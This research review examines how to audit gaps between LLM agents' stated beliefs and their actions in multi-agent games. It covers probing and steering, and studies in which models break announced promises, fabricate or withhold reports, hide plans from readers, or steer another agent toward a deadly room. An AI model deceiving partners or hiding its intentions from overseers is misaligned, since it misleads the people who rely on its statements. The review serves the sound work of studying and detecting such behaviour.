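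The decline may look worse than it is. A move that doubles the odds should raise an agent's confidence from 99% to only 99.5%, but in log-odds this is the same change as going from 50% to 67%. As evidence builds up, tiny errors in measuring a belief can hide the correct change, although they hardly affect what the agent should do.

The standard is also less objective outside the matrix games. For poker and The Chameleon, no program gives the probability of each move, so the researchers used the models' own probabilities of making that move with each possible card or role. The coefficient then measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent with how the model itself would play.

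One possible cause of the decline is how the models keep track of earlier rounds. In round 15, probes on Llama 3.1 70B quickly learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves but took longer to learn the moves in between. An opponent might be able to exploit this by defecting in the middle of a game, though the researchers didn't test such an opponent.

### Would acting on the internal belief pay?

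Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if it had best-responded to the belief the probe decoded. That strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds, because it mainly measures how often the decoded belief was good enough to pick the right action. The researchers represented the model's play by the probabilities it gave to A and B. Suppose A is worth 6 points and B is worth 4, and the model chooses A 99% of the time. It can expect 5.98 points, whereas always choosing A earns 6, so the game counts as one in which the decoded belief did better. Since a language model gives every option at least a small probability, best-responding to the decoded belief scores higher whenever that belief identifies the better action.

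The size of the loss is more informative about the model. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34. It would have scored about 98 if it had best-responded to its decoded belief. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they replaced the model's probabilities with its single most likely action, and when they used its stated beliefs instead of the decoded ones.

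The researchers then tested whether internal beliefs affect choices by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. They used the probe's weights to push the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it played when that belief was true. In the matrix games it did so in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Steering would produce this result if it worked in 40% of trials and had no effect in the rest, since half of those would move the right way by chance.

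In poker, the rate for gpt-oss 20B was only about 50%. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, probably because it relied on the same untrained reading of the secret word that had performed badly before.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt influenced the models' choices far more than the unstated belief appeared to in the researchers' probes, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. One obstacle was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief in the prompt made the choices more balanced. An auditor who always labels cooperation "A" could mistake this preference for a cooperative disposition, so auditors should swap the labels in half the games.

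### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can detect any information that predicts its label, whether or not the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from parts of the final layer that no longer affected the answer, but found little information about the count in parts of the middle layers that did affect it.

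In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B, after a prompt telling the model to answer deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked these by their weight in the probe and by how strongly they influenced the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that both lists shared changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. So the probe was partly reading something the model used, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answers.

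Probes can also succeed on games for trivial reasons. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct identified the opponent's history with perfect accuracy at every layer. But each history contained only one kind of move, so the probe only had to detect which of two very different prompts the model had seen. The paper reports no probe accuracy for the equilibrium action, because the model favoured defection on all 100 prompts, which left no second class for a probe to distinguish.

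Sobotka and colleagues ran several checks on their own probes:

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The probe only adds up the moves in the log | Train a similar formula on the log and payoffs instead of Llama's activations | Almost as accurate for the opponent's strategy, but at chance for the equilibrium and the opponent's type |
| The probe learns the answer by itself | Measure how much the activations shorten the code needed to transmit the opponent's type | Code 1.85 times shorter for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss |
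| A linear probe is too simple for harder inferences | Use a small neural network as the probe | Accuracy fell in the same way as inferences got harder |
| The information disappears before the choice | Train probes on several layers | Still readable in late layers |
| The result depends on wording or on the compressed versions of the models | Change the labels and the story, and test uncompressed Qwen3 models | Broadly the same pattern |

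The first check matters most for the payoff result, which depends on the opponent's strategy. A formula using only the log predicted this strategy almost as well as the probe did, so best-responding to a simple count of past moves would probably also have beaten the models. The payoff result shows that the models made poor use of the information they were given, which could happen without their forming a belief and then ignoring it.

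Sobotka and colleagues respond to the objection that the model may not use what the probe finds. They define an internal belief as an accurate estimate that a linear probe can read at the point of choice, whether or not the model uses it. Each part of the network starts by applying its own linear operation to the activations, so the next part could also read whatever a linear probe can. If the model acts on a different and worse estimate, it is failing to turn available information into good actions, which is what they mean by a gap between belief and action. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't involve changing the model's activations, so it holds however the model reaches its decisions.

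The reply works for a developer who wants the model to play better, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model said what it believed. The researchers trained probes to predict both the model's verbal answer and the true value, and the verbal answer was easier to decode. At the moment of choice, then, the activations contained information about the truth and also about the less accurate answer the model would give if asked. Whether to call the first the model's belief and the second a poor report of it is a choice of terminology. The model's actions can't settle that choice, because best-responding to either would have earned more than the model did.

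### Beliefs that form during reasoning

The models in those experiments answered with a single letter. Many newer models reason in writing first, and their beliefs can change several times before they choose a move. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube followed these changes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as it played the prisoner's dilemma games described earlier against five kinds of opponent. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which kind of opponent it faced, and whether to cooperate. They read the probability of each option from the final layer. This is closer to asking the model than to probing it, because it measures what the model would say if it had to stop there.

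| Opponent | Correctly identified, before and after reasoning | Probability given to the best move, before and after | Point in the reasoning where the belief settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 | 29% |
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 | 40% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 | 88% |

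The model typically didn't settle on a move until 98% of the way through its reasoning, after it had settled on a belief. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in the choice of move better than the reverse. This is consistent with the belief shaping the choice, but the same earlier sentences in the reasoning could also have shaped both. In the maze study described in the previous section, gpt-oss-20b usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so the late choice may be particular to the model or game studied here.

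Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The model often identified the strategy correctly and then changed its mind. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had favoured tit-for-tat earlier. In one example from the tenth round, it was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67 of its reasoning. It then found one of its own old defections in the log. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen to nearly zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

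Once the model had settled on a wrong answer, it rarely reconsidered. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model expressed confusion less often as a game went on, and that its confidence grew whether or not its belief was right. An auditor who asked for the model's belief only at the end of its reasoning would record a confident mistake and miss that the model had found the right answer earlier.

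The model's accuracy of 0.26 with the random opponent is barely better than a guess among five options. It still gave the best move, defection, a probability of 0.87, because defection is also the best reply to a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator, and grim trigger after the first defection. A model that defected nine times in ten regardless of its beliefs would do well against four of these opponents and badly against tit-for-tat, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The tit-for-tat games are better evidence that the model's beliefs affect its moves, because it tended to cooperate in the rounds in which it had identified its opponent.

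Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a layer's activations make more likely later in the text. In one game against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote anything similar. Words about exploitation appeared in the lens but never in the written reasoning in 74% of all rounds, and words about punishment did so in 71%.

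These words varied with the opponent. Those about punishment appeared least often against the two opponents that always make the same move, and more often against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which retaliate. But they appeared most often against the random player, which never retaliates, so they don't simply reflect what the opponent was doing. The lens also lists 20 candidate words at each position, so a long piece of reasoning has many chances to produce a match. The researchers did not remove these ideas from the activations to see whether the model would play differently, so it is unclear whether the ideas influenced its moves.

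### What this means for questionnaires

The clearest evidence that a model's self-descriptions and behaviour can have different internal sources comes from research on risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with two questionnaires and two tasks that measure how much risk a player accepts. They found that the activation directions that change a model's reported appetite for risk are largely separate from those that change how much risk it takes.

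A questionnaire can't replace a test of behaviour. After a developer modifies a model, it may describe itself as more cautious without changing its choices, or its choices may change while its answers stay the same. Even when answers and choices agree, they may come from separate processes that happen to match, and the agreement may not last through the next round of training. Kocielnik and colleagues call such agreement weak evidence of a shared disposition.

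The finding fits the weak correlations between questionnaires and behaviour reported earlier, and it suggests that better wording alone may not strengthen them. But it covers only one trait, and each task was a single decision. A model's claims about its cooperation in a repeated game might match its behaviour more closely, because it can check its own past moves.

### What can a probe add to a verbal audit?

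A probe gives the auditor a second reading of the same belief, and comparing the two can narrow down why an answer is wrong:

| Stated belief | Probe reading | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the information and can report it |
| Wrong | Right | The information is available, but the answer doesn't reflect it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model hasn't worked out the answer, or the probe can't read it |
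| Right | Wrong | The probe is too crude, as it was for the secret word |

In the second case, the auditor should first reword the question and let the model reason before it answers. If the stated belief then matches the probe's output, the original question caused the mismatch.

Asking a model about its beliefs can change how it plays. Probes also avoid this problem because they only read activations that the model produces anyway, so the auditor can take a reading before every move without adding to the prompt.

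Each probe has to be trained on many games in which the right answer is known, and a new model needs a new probe. A probe trained against opponents that choose at random may be inaccurate against tit-for-tat, so the auditor has to test it on games like those in the audit. The agent's beliefs about itself are harder to label, because the auditor can't look up the right answer in a program. The auditor could instead have the model choose many times from the same history, as in the resampling method described earlier, and train the probe to predict how often it cooperates.

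The main restriction on probing is access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can get these from models whose weights are public, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. The services through which they use GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't provide activations, so they can't probe those models, though the companies that run them could.

Sobotka and colleagues could repeat only the verbal tests on closed models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, usually stated much more accurate beliefs, and their updates deteriorated more slowly over the rounds. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, would have earned more by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Results from open models that answer with a single letter may therefore be a poor guide to stronger models that reason first. Outside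 auditors of those stronger models still have to rely on questions and the record of play.

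## When is a mismatch an error, and when is it deception?

Suppose an agent tells its opponent, "I will cooperate in this round," and then defects. The log shows that the statement was false, but it doesn't show why. At least four explanations fit the same record:

- **Mistaken belief.** The agent believed what it said. It may have confused the labels of the two moves and thought that it was cooperating.
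- **Change of mind.** The agent meant to cooperate when it spoke, then saw something, such as the opponent's reply, that made defection look better.
- **Failure to carry out a plan.** The agent still meant to cooperate but named the wrong move, or the software replaced an unreadable answer with a default.
- **Deliberate falsehood.** The agent already meant to defect when it spoke, and it spoke to influence the opponent.

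Only a deliberate falsehood is deception in the ordinary sense. Even a flattering error, such as a model's overestimate of its own altruism, may be an honest mistake. To tell the explanations apart, an auditor needs evidence from outside the statement and the move:

| Explanation | Private statement made beforehand | When the intention changes | Effect of making falsehood unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
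| Mistaken belief | Agrees with the public one | It doesn't | Little or none |
| Change of mind | Agrees with the public one | After new information arrives | Depends on the new information |
| Failure to carry out a plan | Agrees with the public one | It doesn't | Little or none |
| Deliberate falsehood | Contradicts the public one | Before the agent speaks | Falsehoods become rarer |

Whether the agent stands to gain also matters. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a misrepresented action as deception only if the agent could expect to earn more points by misrepresenting it. The paper compares how often models misrepresent their actions when small changes to a game alter that incentive.

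### Private plans and public announcements

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) collected a private statement before every public one. In each round, five agents privately wrote down the action they intended, what they would announce and how they would react to the others. They then announced their actions in turn, saw all the announcements and made their final choices, which did not have to match what they had announced. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each of the other agents from 1 to 5.

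The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games of ten rounds. The table covers groups in which all five agents ran on the same model, and each cell is based on 1,000 decisions. The first figure is the share of announcements that the agents broke. The figure in brackets is the share of those broken announcements that had already contradicted the agent's private plan.

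| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: the group splits the bill, which rewards ordering the expensive dish | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol bar: going pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must bear a cost or everyone loses more | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
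| Tragedy of the commons: the lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (–) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

Together, the agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of the broken ones had contradicted the plan. These contradictions made up 65% of broken announcements for GPT-5.2, 74% for Claude and 93% for Llama. No model was generally honest or dishonest. Claude, for example, kept every announcement in the weakest-link game and broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma.

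These percentages need a chance baseline. If an agent in a two-option game chose its plan, announcement and action independently, using the same odds for all three, half of its broken announcements would contradict its plan, even though it had not planned to deceive. The figures near 100% in the diner's dilemma are far above that baseline, but GPT-5.2's 32.3% in the El Farol bar is below it.

In the three games with six options, the chance baseline depends on how the researchers counted. Their formula includes any broken announcement that differed from the plan, and an agent choosing evenly at random would meet that condition in 83% of its broken announcements. In the text, they also require the final action to match the plan, which would lower the baseline to 17%. GPT-5.2's 54.2% in the tragedy of the commons is below chance by the formula and well above chance by the text.

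GPT-5.2's behaviour in the volunteer's dilemma looks more like a change of mind. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this study, attributes it to GPT-5.2 sincerely offering to volunteer, then withdrawing when it saw that others had offered too. But the agent was also asked to state in its private plan how it would react to the others. The classification uses only the intended action, so an agent that planned from the start to withdraw if anyone else volunteered would count as impulsive.

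### Did the falsehoods last, and did they pay?

In some games, the agents kept making false announcements for all ten rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama broke at least 95% in every round of the El Farol bar. In other games, the agents became more honest. In the public goods game, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's share fell from 100% to 8%.

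Agents that became honest didn't always become cooperative. Judging by average payoffs in the last round of the public goods game, the GPT-5.2 agents contributed almost nothing, while the Claude agents contributed about two of their five tokens. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but this was because it changed its announcements. It ordered the expensive dish almost every time in both rounds.

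In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 repeatedly promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, which always earns more. This fits an attempt to deceive, because the model would have earned even more if the others had believed the promise and ordered the cheap dish. But nobody seems to have believed it. The agents' trust in each other averaged 1.17 out of 5, and all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round.

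Llama's false announcements are much harder to read as deception, because Llama gained nothing from them. The typology still classifies nearly all of them as "premeditated deception". Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. Each would have earned 3.8 points more a round by doing what it had announced. In the El Farol bar game, they announced that they would go to the bar, then stayed at home and earned nothing. When one Claude agent joined four Llama agents in that game and announced first, it averaged 7.40 points a round and they averaged 0.04.

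### Do models agree on what an announcement means?

A broken announcement misleads only listeners who take it as a commitment. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that neither bind the sender nor directly affect payoffs. In the diner's dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first averaged 0.82 points when grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. When grouped with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points each.

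Their data don't fit this explanation well. The payoffs imply that the majority almost always ordered the expensive dish, and that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Yet GPT-5.2 broke 79% of its announcements in these groups and Claude only 14%, so Llama lost more to the majority that usually told it the truth. Llama also ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where everyone had announced the expensive one. It may have favoured the cheap dish whatever the others said.

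The researchers' advice to test combinations of models before deploying them together holds under either explanation. To find out whether models read announcements differently, an auditor could give Llama the same history with only the others' announcements changed and see whether its order changes.

### Promises the models didn't make

Models also break promises when they have no chance to plan a lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-shot versions of the same six games. The researchers assigned each model an announcement, showed it the other players' announcements and asked for its private choice. The models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases.

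The researchers then used GPT-5.1 to check the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures for signs that the model knew it was breaking a promise. The possible findings ranged from no mention of the announcement to explicit talk of others being unable to see the choice. The reasoning didn't mention the announcement in 18.6% of cases for Qwen3 235B and 83.3% for GPT-5 mini. For most models, the reasoning in a majority of cases either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. The researchers describe this as unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception.

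Since the models hadn't chosen these announcements, a departure can't show that a model lied when "making" the promise. A model might also have ignored the announcement because the announcement didn't affect the payoffs. The study is better evidence that models respond to incentives. When a departure could benefit the model without harming the group, models departed 72.9% of the time. The rate fell to 38.4% when a departure could benefit the model at the group's expense, and to 19.3% when it would benefit neither, a pattern that random slips wouldn't produce.

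Models that break promises equally often can also differ in how often they take gains at the group's expense. Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both broke 56.6% of their assigned promises, but Qwen took 52% of the opportunities for such gains and Claude took 34%.

These gains assume that the other players do what they announced. A model in the volunteer's dilemma may break its promise to volunteer because it expects someone else to do so. But if nobody else had announced that they would volunteer, the analysis records a choice that harmed everyone, including the model. To know what the model hoped to gain, an auditor would have to ask what it expected the others to do.

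### Does the protocol produce the plans?

Agents said little about deception in the one-shot games but made detailed plans for it in the repeated games. The protocol for the repeated games required a plan, which may explain the difference. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) investigated this possibility with a simulation that had no payoff table and no compulsory announcements.

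Four GPT-5.4 agents explored a world of four regions and tried to keep a shared settlement supplied with food and water for ten rounds. Each could see only its current region. Before acting, each agent wrote a private plan and could send a public message, a private one, or both. In the "aligned" groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In the competitive groups, each tried to end with the most resources. Mixed groups combined these goals with a third, to visit every region. The researchers ran 50 games of each kind.

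A program labelled each report by comparing it with what the sender had personally seen:

- **Fabrication:** the agent described a region it had never visited, or claimed resources or events it had not observed.
- **Omission:** it had seen an event but said that nothing had happened.
- **Distortion:** it described a large quantity vaguely, for example by writing "some" when it had seen at least five units.

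The program left out reports it couldn't check. GPT-5.4 then compared each private plan with the labels. It classed a round as premeditated if the plan described the same kind of deception the agent then carried out. This included rounds where the agent planned to withhold information and then stayed silent. If the agent deceived without such a plan, the round counted as impulsive.

| Group | Reports labelled deceptive | Premeditated rounds | Impulsive rounds | Premeditated rounds with no deceptive message |
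|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 85.2% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 92.9% |

The aligned agents had the highest rate of deceptive messages but rarely planned them. The competitive agents sent about half as many messages and mostly planned to keep quiet. The researchers conclude that when agents are free to say nothing, planned deception shifts from false promises to silence.

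Shi explains that the program counts a true second-hand report as fabrication, so the 28.65% is not a rate of lying. If one agent finds gold in the mines and tells another, and the second passes the news on without having been there, the program labels the second agent's message deceptive. Agents trying to help each other have more reason to relay news, so this rule may explain some of the difference between the groups. Deception rates also varied with the agents' positions. In the aligned groups, two of the four agents had rates of about 38% and the others had 18% and 23%, although all four had the same model and goal.

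Some reports were plainly false. In one trial with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, an agent in a forest with no water reported finding three units of it in the first round. It had no reason to mislead anyone, so this looks more like invention than strategy. Fabrication became two to seven times more common between the first round and the last, as supplies ran down and threats increased.

The evidence for planned silence also has a weakness. According to the published abstract, the prompts didn't refer to deception or strategy, but in the prompt printed in the thesis, agents are asked for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share" and told to consider what is in their interest to keep private. A competitive agent that plans to withhold information is therefore partly responding to the prompt. It also had no obligation to report anything, so its silence isn't necessarily deceptive.

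The size of the effect is also uncertain. Another table in the thesis gives different results for the same three conditions, including premeditation in 42.35% of competitive rounds instead of 24.65%. Revisions to the classifier may explain the difference. Aligned agents have the highest rate of deceptive messages in both tables.

A model's silence about an action is easier to interpret if we know how often it announces other actions. *Age of LLM* (2026) makes this comparison in a two-player war game, where models announced 41% of tank production but only 14% of missile silo construction. The paper calls this an asymmetry rather than proof of a concealment strategy. The models also announced 48% of missile launches, which the paper takes as a sign that they hide the preparation but not the launch.

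Active misdirection is stronger evidence of intent than silence. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room will kill whoever enters it. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both behaved deceptively in every run, but Claude proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of runs, while Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in only 6% of runs. An auditor couldn't have detected these differences by checking who gained, because the informed agent ended up alone in a room with food in 91% of all runs, about as often when it was honest as when it was deceptive.

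### Open defection, broken promises and beliefs about others

An agent can also refuse to cooperate without lying about it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had six models play a public goods game in groups of five, then added messages, elections and a manager who could punish or reward the others. Without messages or a manager, Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus never did. The researchers call Grok an honest defector, with a deception rate of 0.9%, and Qwen a liar that broke 19 of its 143 explicit promises (13.3%).

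The contrast combines results from different games. The low contribution rates come from games in which agents couldn't speak, so Qwen must have made its promises in other games. Grok was an open defector only in that it seldom promised more than it gave. When agents could send public and private messages, still without a manager, Grok contributed in 95% of rounds.

Under the published prompt, an agent gives its public message and its contribution in a single reply. If the games ran that way, an agent that broke a promise saw nothing new after making it, so it can't have changed its mind in response to the others' messages. It may still have failed to connect the two parts of its reply.

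Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok made no false promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why. When punishment was anonymous, their false-promise rates rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. We would expect this pattern if the falsehoods were deliberate, but the differences are small, and the researchers ran only five trials per condition and report no margins of error. Qwen's rate hardly changed, at 21.4% and 21.7%. Adding a manager made Qwen contribute far more often but did not make its promises reliable. Its falsehoods could be a fixed habit or a persistent error as easily as a strategy.

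Seyedin and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the other players mattered, by telling agents that the others were AI systems, humans, a mixture of the two, or of unknown type. Five of the six models contributed in 96% to 100% of rounds whatever they were told. Qwen contributed in 88.5% of rounds when told the others' type was unknown and 96.5% when told they were human, but its deception rate did not change. The researchers conclude that institutions, rather than beliefs about opponents, drive the models' behaviour.

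That conclusion is too broad. These groups had elected managers and free communication, so most models already contributed almost all the time and had little room to change. The researchers supplied the beliefs and didn't ask whether the agents accepted them. These beliefs also differed only in what kind of player the others were said to be. A belief that the others will contribute nothing, or that they will believe a false promise, could matter much more.

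### The private plan is also a self-report

Every claim about premeditation in these studies relies on what the model wrote. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "self-reported premeditation". A plan that contradicts the announcement shows that the model produced two incompatible statements, but not that the plan was the true one or that it caused what the model did next.

The plan may have contributed to the false announcement. In *When Agents Lie*, the planning prompt has separate questions for what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. Later prompts repeat the plan, and the last one is for the agent's "ACTUAL action", which is labelled as private. An agent that then follows its plan may be staying consistent with the text in its prompt. To test this, an auditor could run the same games without the planning stage, and others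 in which the agent writes a plan but doesn't see it again. If false announcements became much rarer, the protocol would be responsible for many of them.

A missing plan doesn't prove honesty either. A model may leave its reasons unwritten, or write an innocent plan because it suspects that someone will read it. With an open-weight model, the auditor could use a probe to detect the intended action while the model writes its announcement. This check wouldn't depend on the model's words, but it would have the limits described earlier. With a closed model, the auditor can restore the same history many times and collect the plan, announcement and action from each run. If the agent plans to defect but promises to cooperate in nearly every run, the mismatch is probably not due to chance. If the plans, announcements and actions all vary between runs, a single contradiction is only weak evidence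 of deception.

Deception also depends on what the speaker expects the listener to believe. *When Agents Lie* asked agents how much they trusted the others, but not whether they expected the others to trust them. If an agent privately plans to defect, promises to cooperate and estimates a 90% chance that its opponent will believe the promise, that would be much better evidence of an attempt to deceive. The auditor could then test whether the agent still makes the promise when told that its opponent can't read the message.

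## How serious is a given mismatch?

The size of a belief-behaviour gap doesn't determine how much damage it does. In the stag hunt introduced earlier, a joint stag hunt earns 4 points and hare always earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than 75% likely to hunt it. Suppose four agents each choose the best response to their own stated belief:

| Stated chance that the other player hunts stag | True chance | Signed error | Agent's choice | Expected points | Best available | Loss per round |
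|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | Stag | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.15 | Stag | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | +0.65 | Stag | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.50 | Hare | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The first two agents make the same error and the same choice, but only the second loses anything. The fourth agent loses nothing from its error, which is more than three times as large as theirs.

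The last column is regret against the truth, which uses the opponent's true probability instead of the agent's stated belief. All four agents have zero regret under their stated beliefs, because each did what its belief implied. An agent can also have regret under its stated belief but none against the truth. For example, an agent that states 0.85 but hunts hare against an opponent whose true chance of hunting stag is 0.70 gives up 0.4 points under its stated belief but loses nothing against the truth, because acting against its belief offsets the error in that belief.

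In this game, an agent that acts on its belief loses nothing if the belief and the truth are on the same side of 75%. If they are on opposite sides, it loses four times the distance between the truth and 75%. That distance is never greater than the error, so the loss is at most four times the error. In a single round, a small error therefore causes at most a small loss, while a large error may or may not cause a large one.

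Repetition can make a mismatch more serious, because the opponent responds to the agent's moves. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, an agent loses no points by mistaking a random player for a constant defector, but it loses many by mistaking a tit-for-tat player for a constant defector.

### Five dimensions

An auditor can describe a mismatch more fully by recording the five things below. They help organise the evidence, but they are not a validated scale, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one score.

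| Dimension | What the auditor asks | Audits that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How far is the belief from the behaviour? | Xie and colleagues, Joshi |
| Direction | Is the belief too high or too low? | Andric, Hu and colleagues |
| Persistence | Does the error survive evidence against it? | Das and Dube, Sobotka and colleagues |
| Cost | Who loses by it, and how much? | Xie and colleagues for the agent, Shi and colleagues for the group |
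| Intent | Did the agent mean to mislead? | Shi and colleagues |

Each audit in the table covers only some of the dimensions. The auditor should measure a mismatch's size and cost from the game record where possible, because language models acting as auditors judged size much less reliably than direction. Judging intent requires the separate evidence described in the previous section.

### Whose goodwill does the agent overestimate?

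An agent that overestimates its partner's goodwill mainly exposes itself, and whoever it acts for, to exploitation. The agent that expects its partner to hunt stag 85% of the time, when the partner does so 20% of the time, gives up 2.2 points a round.

Underestimating a partner can hurt both sides. When an agent mistakes tit-for-tat for a constant defector and defects throughout, it loses 36 points over 20 rounds. Tit-for-tat loses 41, earning 19 points instead of 60.

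If an agent overestimates its own goodwill, those who rely on its description lose out. Suppose an agent tells a new partner that it hunts stag in 90% of rounds but does so in only half of them. A partner that believes this will hunt stag and earn an average of 2 points a round, instead of the 3 it would get by hunting hare. The agent gains, because its stag hunts now succeed. Its score therefore gives it no reason to correct the description, and an auditor can't detect the problem from that score.

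Developers would be in the partner's position if they decided how much to supervise an agent by asking it how it behaves. If the agent underestimated its own goodwill, they would supervise it more than necessary, which is usually a less serious mistake than supervising it too little.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that don't

In the prisoner's dilemma games of Das and Dube, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sometimes misidentified an unconditional cooperator in the early rounds and cooperated with it, although defecting would have earned more. By rounds 11 to 20 it had usually recognised its opponent and stopped losing points to this mistake. In one game it cooperated for the first seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23.

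When the model mistook a tit-for-tat player for a constant defector, the mistake tended to get worse, because the model's own defections provoked the defections that seemed to confirm it. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the ten-round history in its prompt looked exactly as it would have against a constant defector, so it contained no contrary evidence that the model could have ignored.

The agent could have obtained evidence against its belief by cooperating once, which would have lost it 1 point with the payoffs in this example. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated in the next round, and a return to mutual cooperation would have earned the agent 2 extra points in every round after that. To judge persistence fairly, an auditor should record whether the agent saw evidence against its belief and, if it didn't, whether a test that sacrificed few points would have produced some.

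Scoring each round separately can hide how many points such a mistake loses. Once an agent has set off grim trigger, defection is the best move in every later round. An agent that defects from the first round therefore seems to play perfectly from the second round on, although it finishes with 24 points when it could have had 60. Das and Dube report that the model's bias towards defection hurt it against grim trigger, which never stops retaliating. The auditor has to calculate regret over the whole plan to see this loss.

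An agent may also fail to improve because its opponent is hard to predict. *Theory of Scene* (2026) compares three methods in which language-model agents predict which target another agent will choose. In competitive games, even when the agents could see the other's past choices, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time, no better than on the first step. In cooperative games, accuracy stayed above 70%. The paper attributes the poor competitive results to the difficulty of predicting an agent of the same kind. But a competitor has reason to avoid the target that others expect it to choose, so even a good forecaster might not improve much.

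### Do larger gaps predict worse conduct?

Auditors can't simply rank agents by the size of the gap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests treating the distance between an agent's predictions and the other agents' actual behaviour as a sign that the agent reasons poorly about others, which can make coordination fail. This is a sensible warning sign, but the stag hunt shows that auditors still need to calculate how much the errors reduce payoffs.

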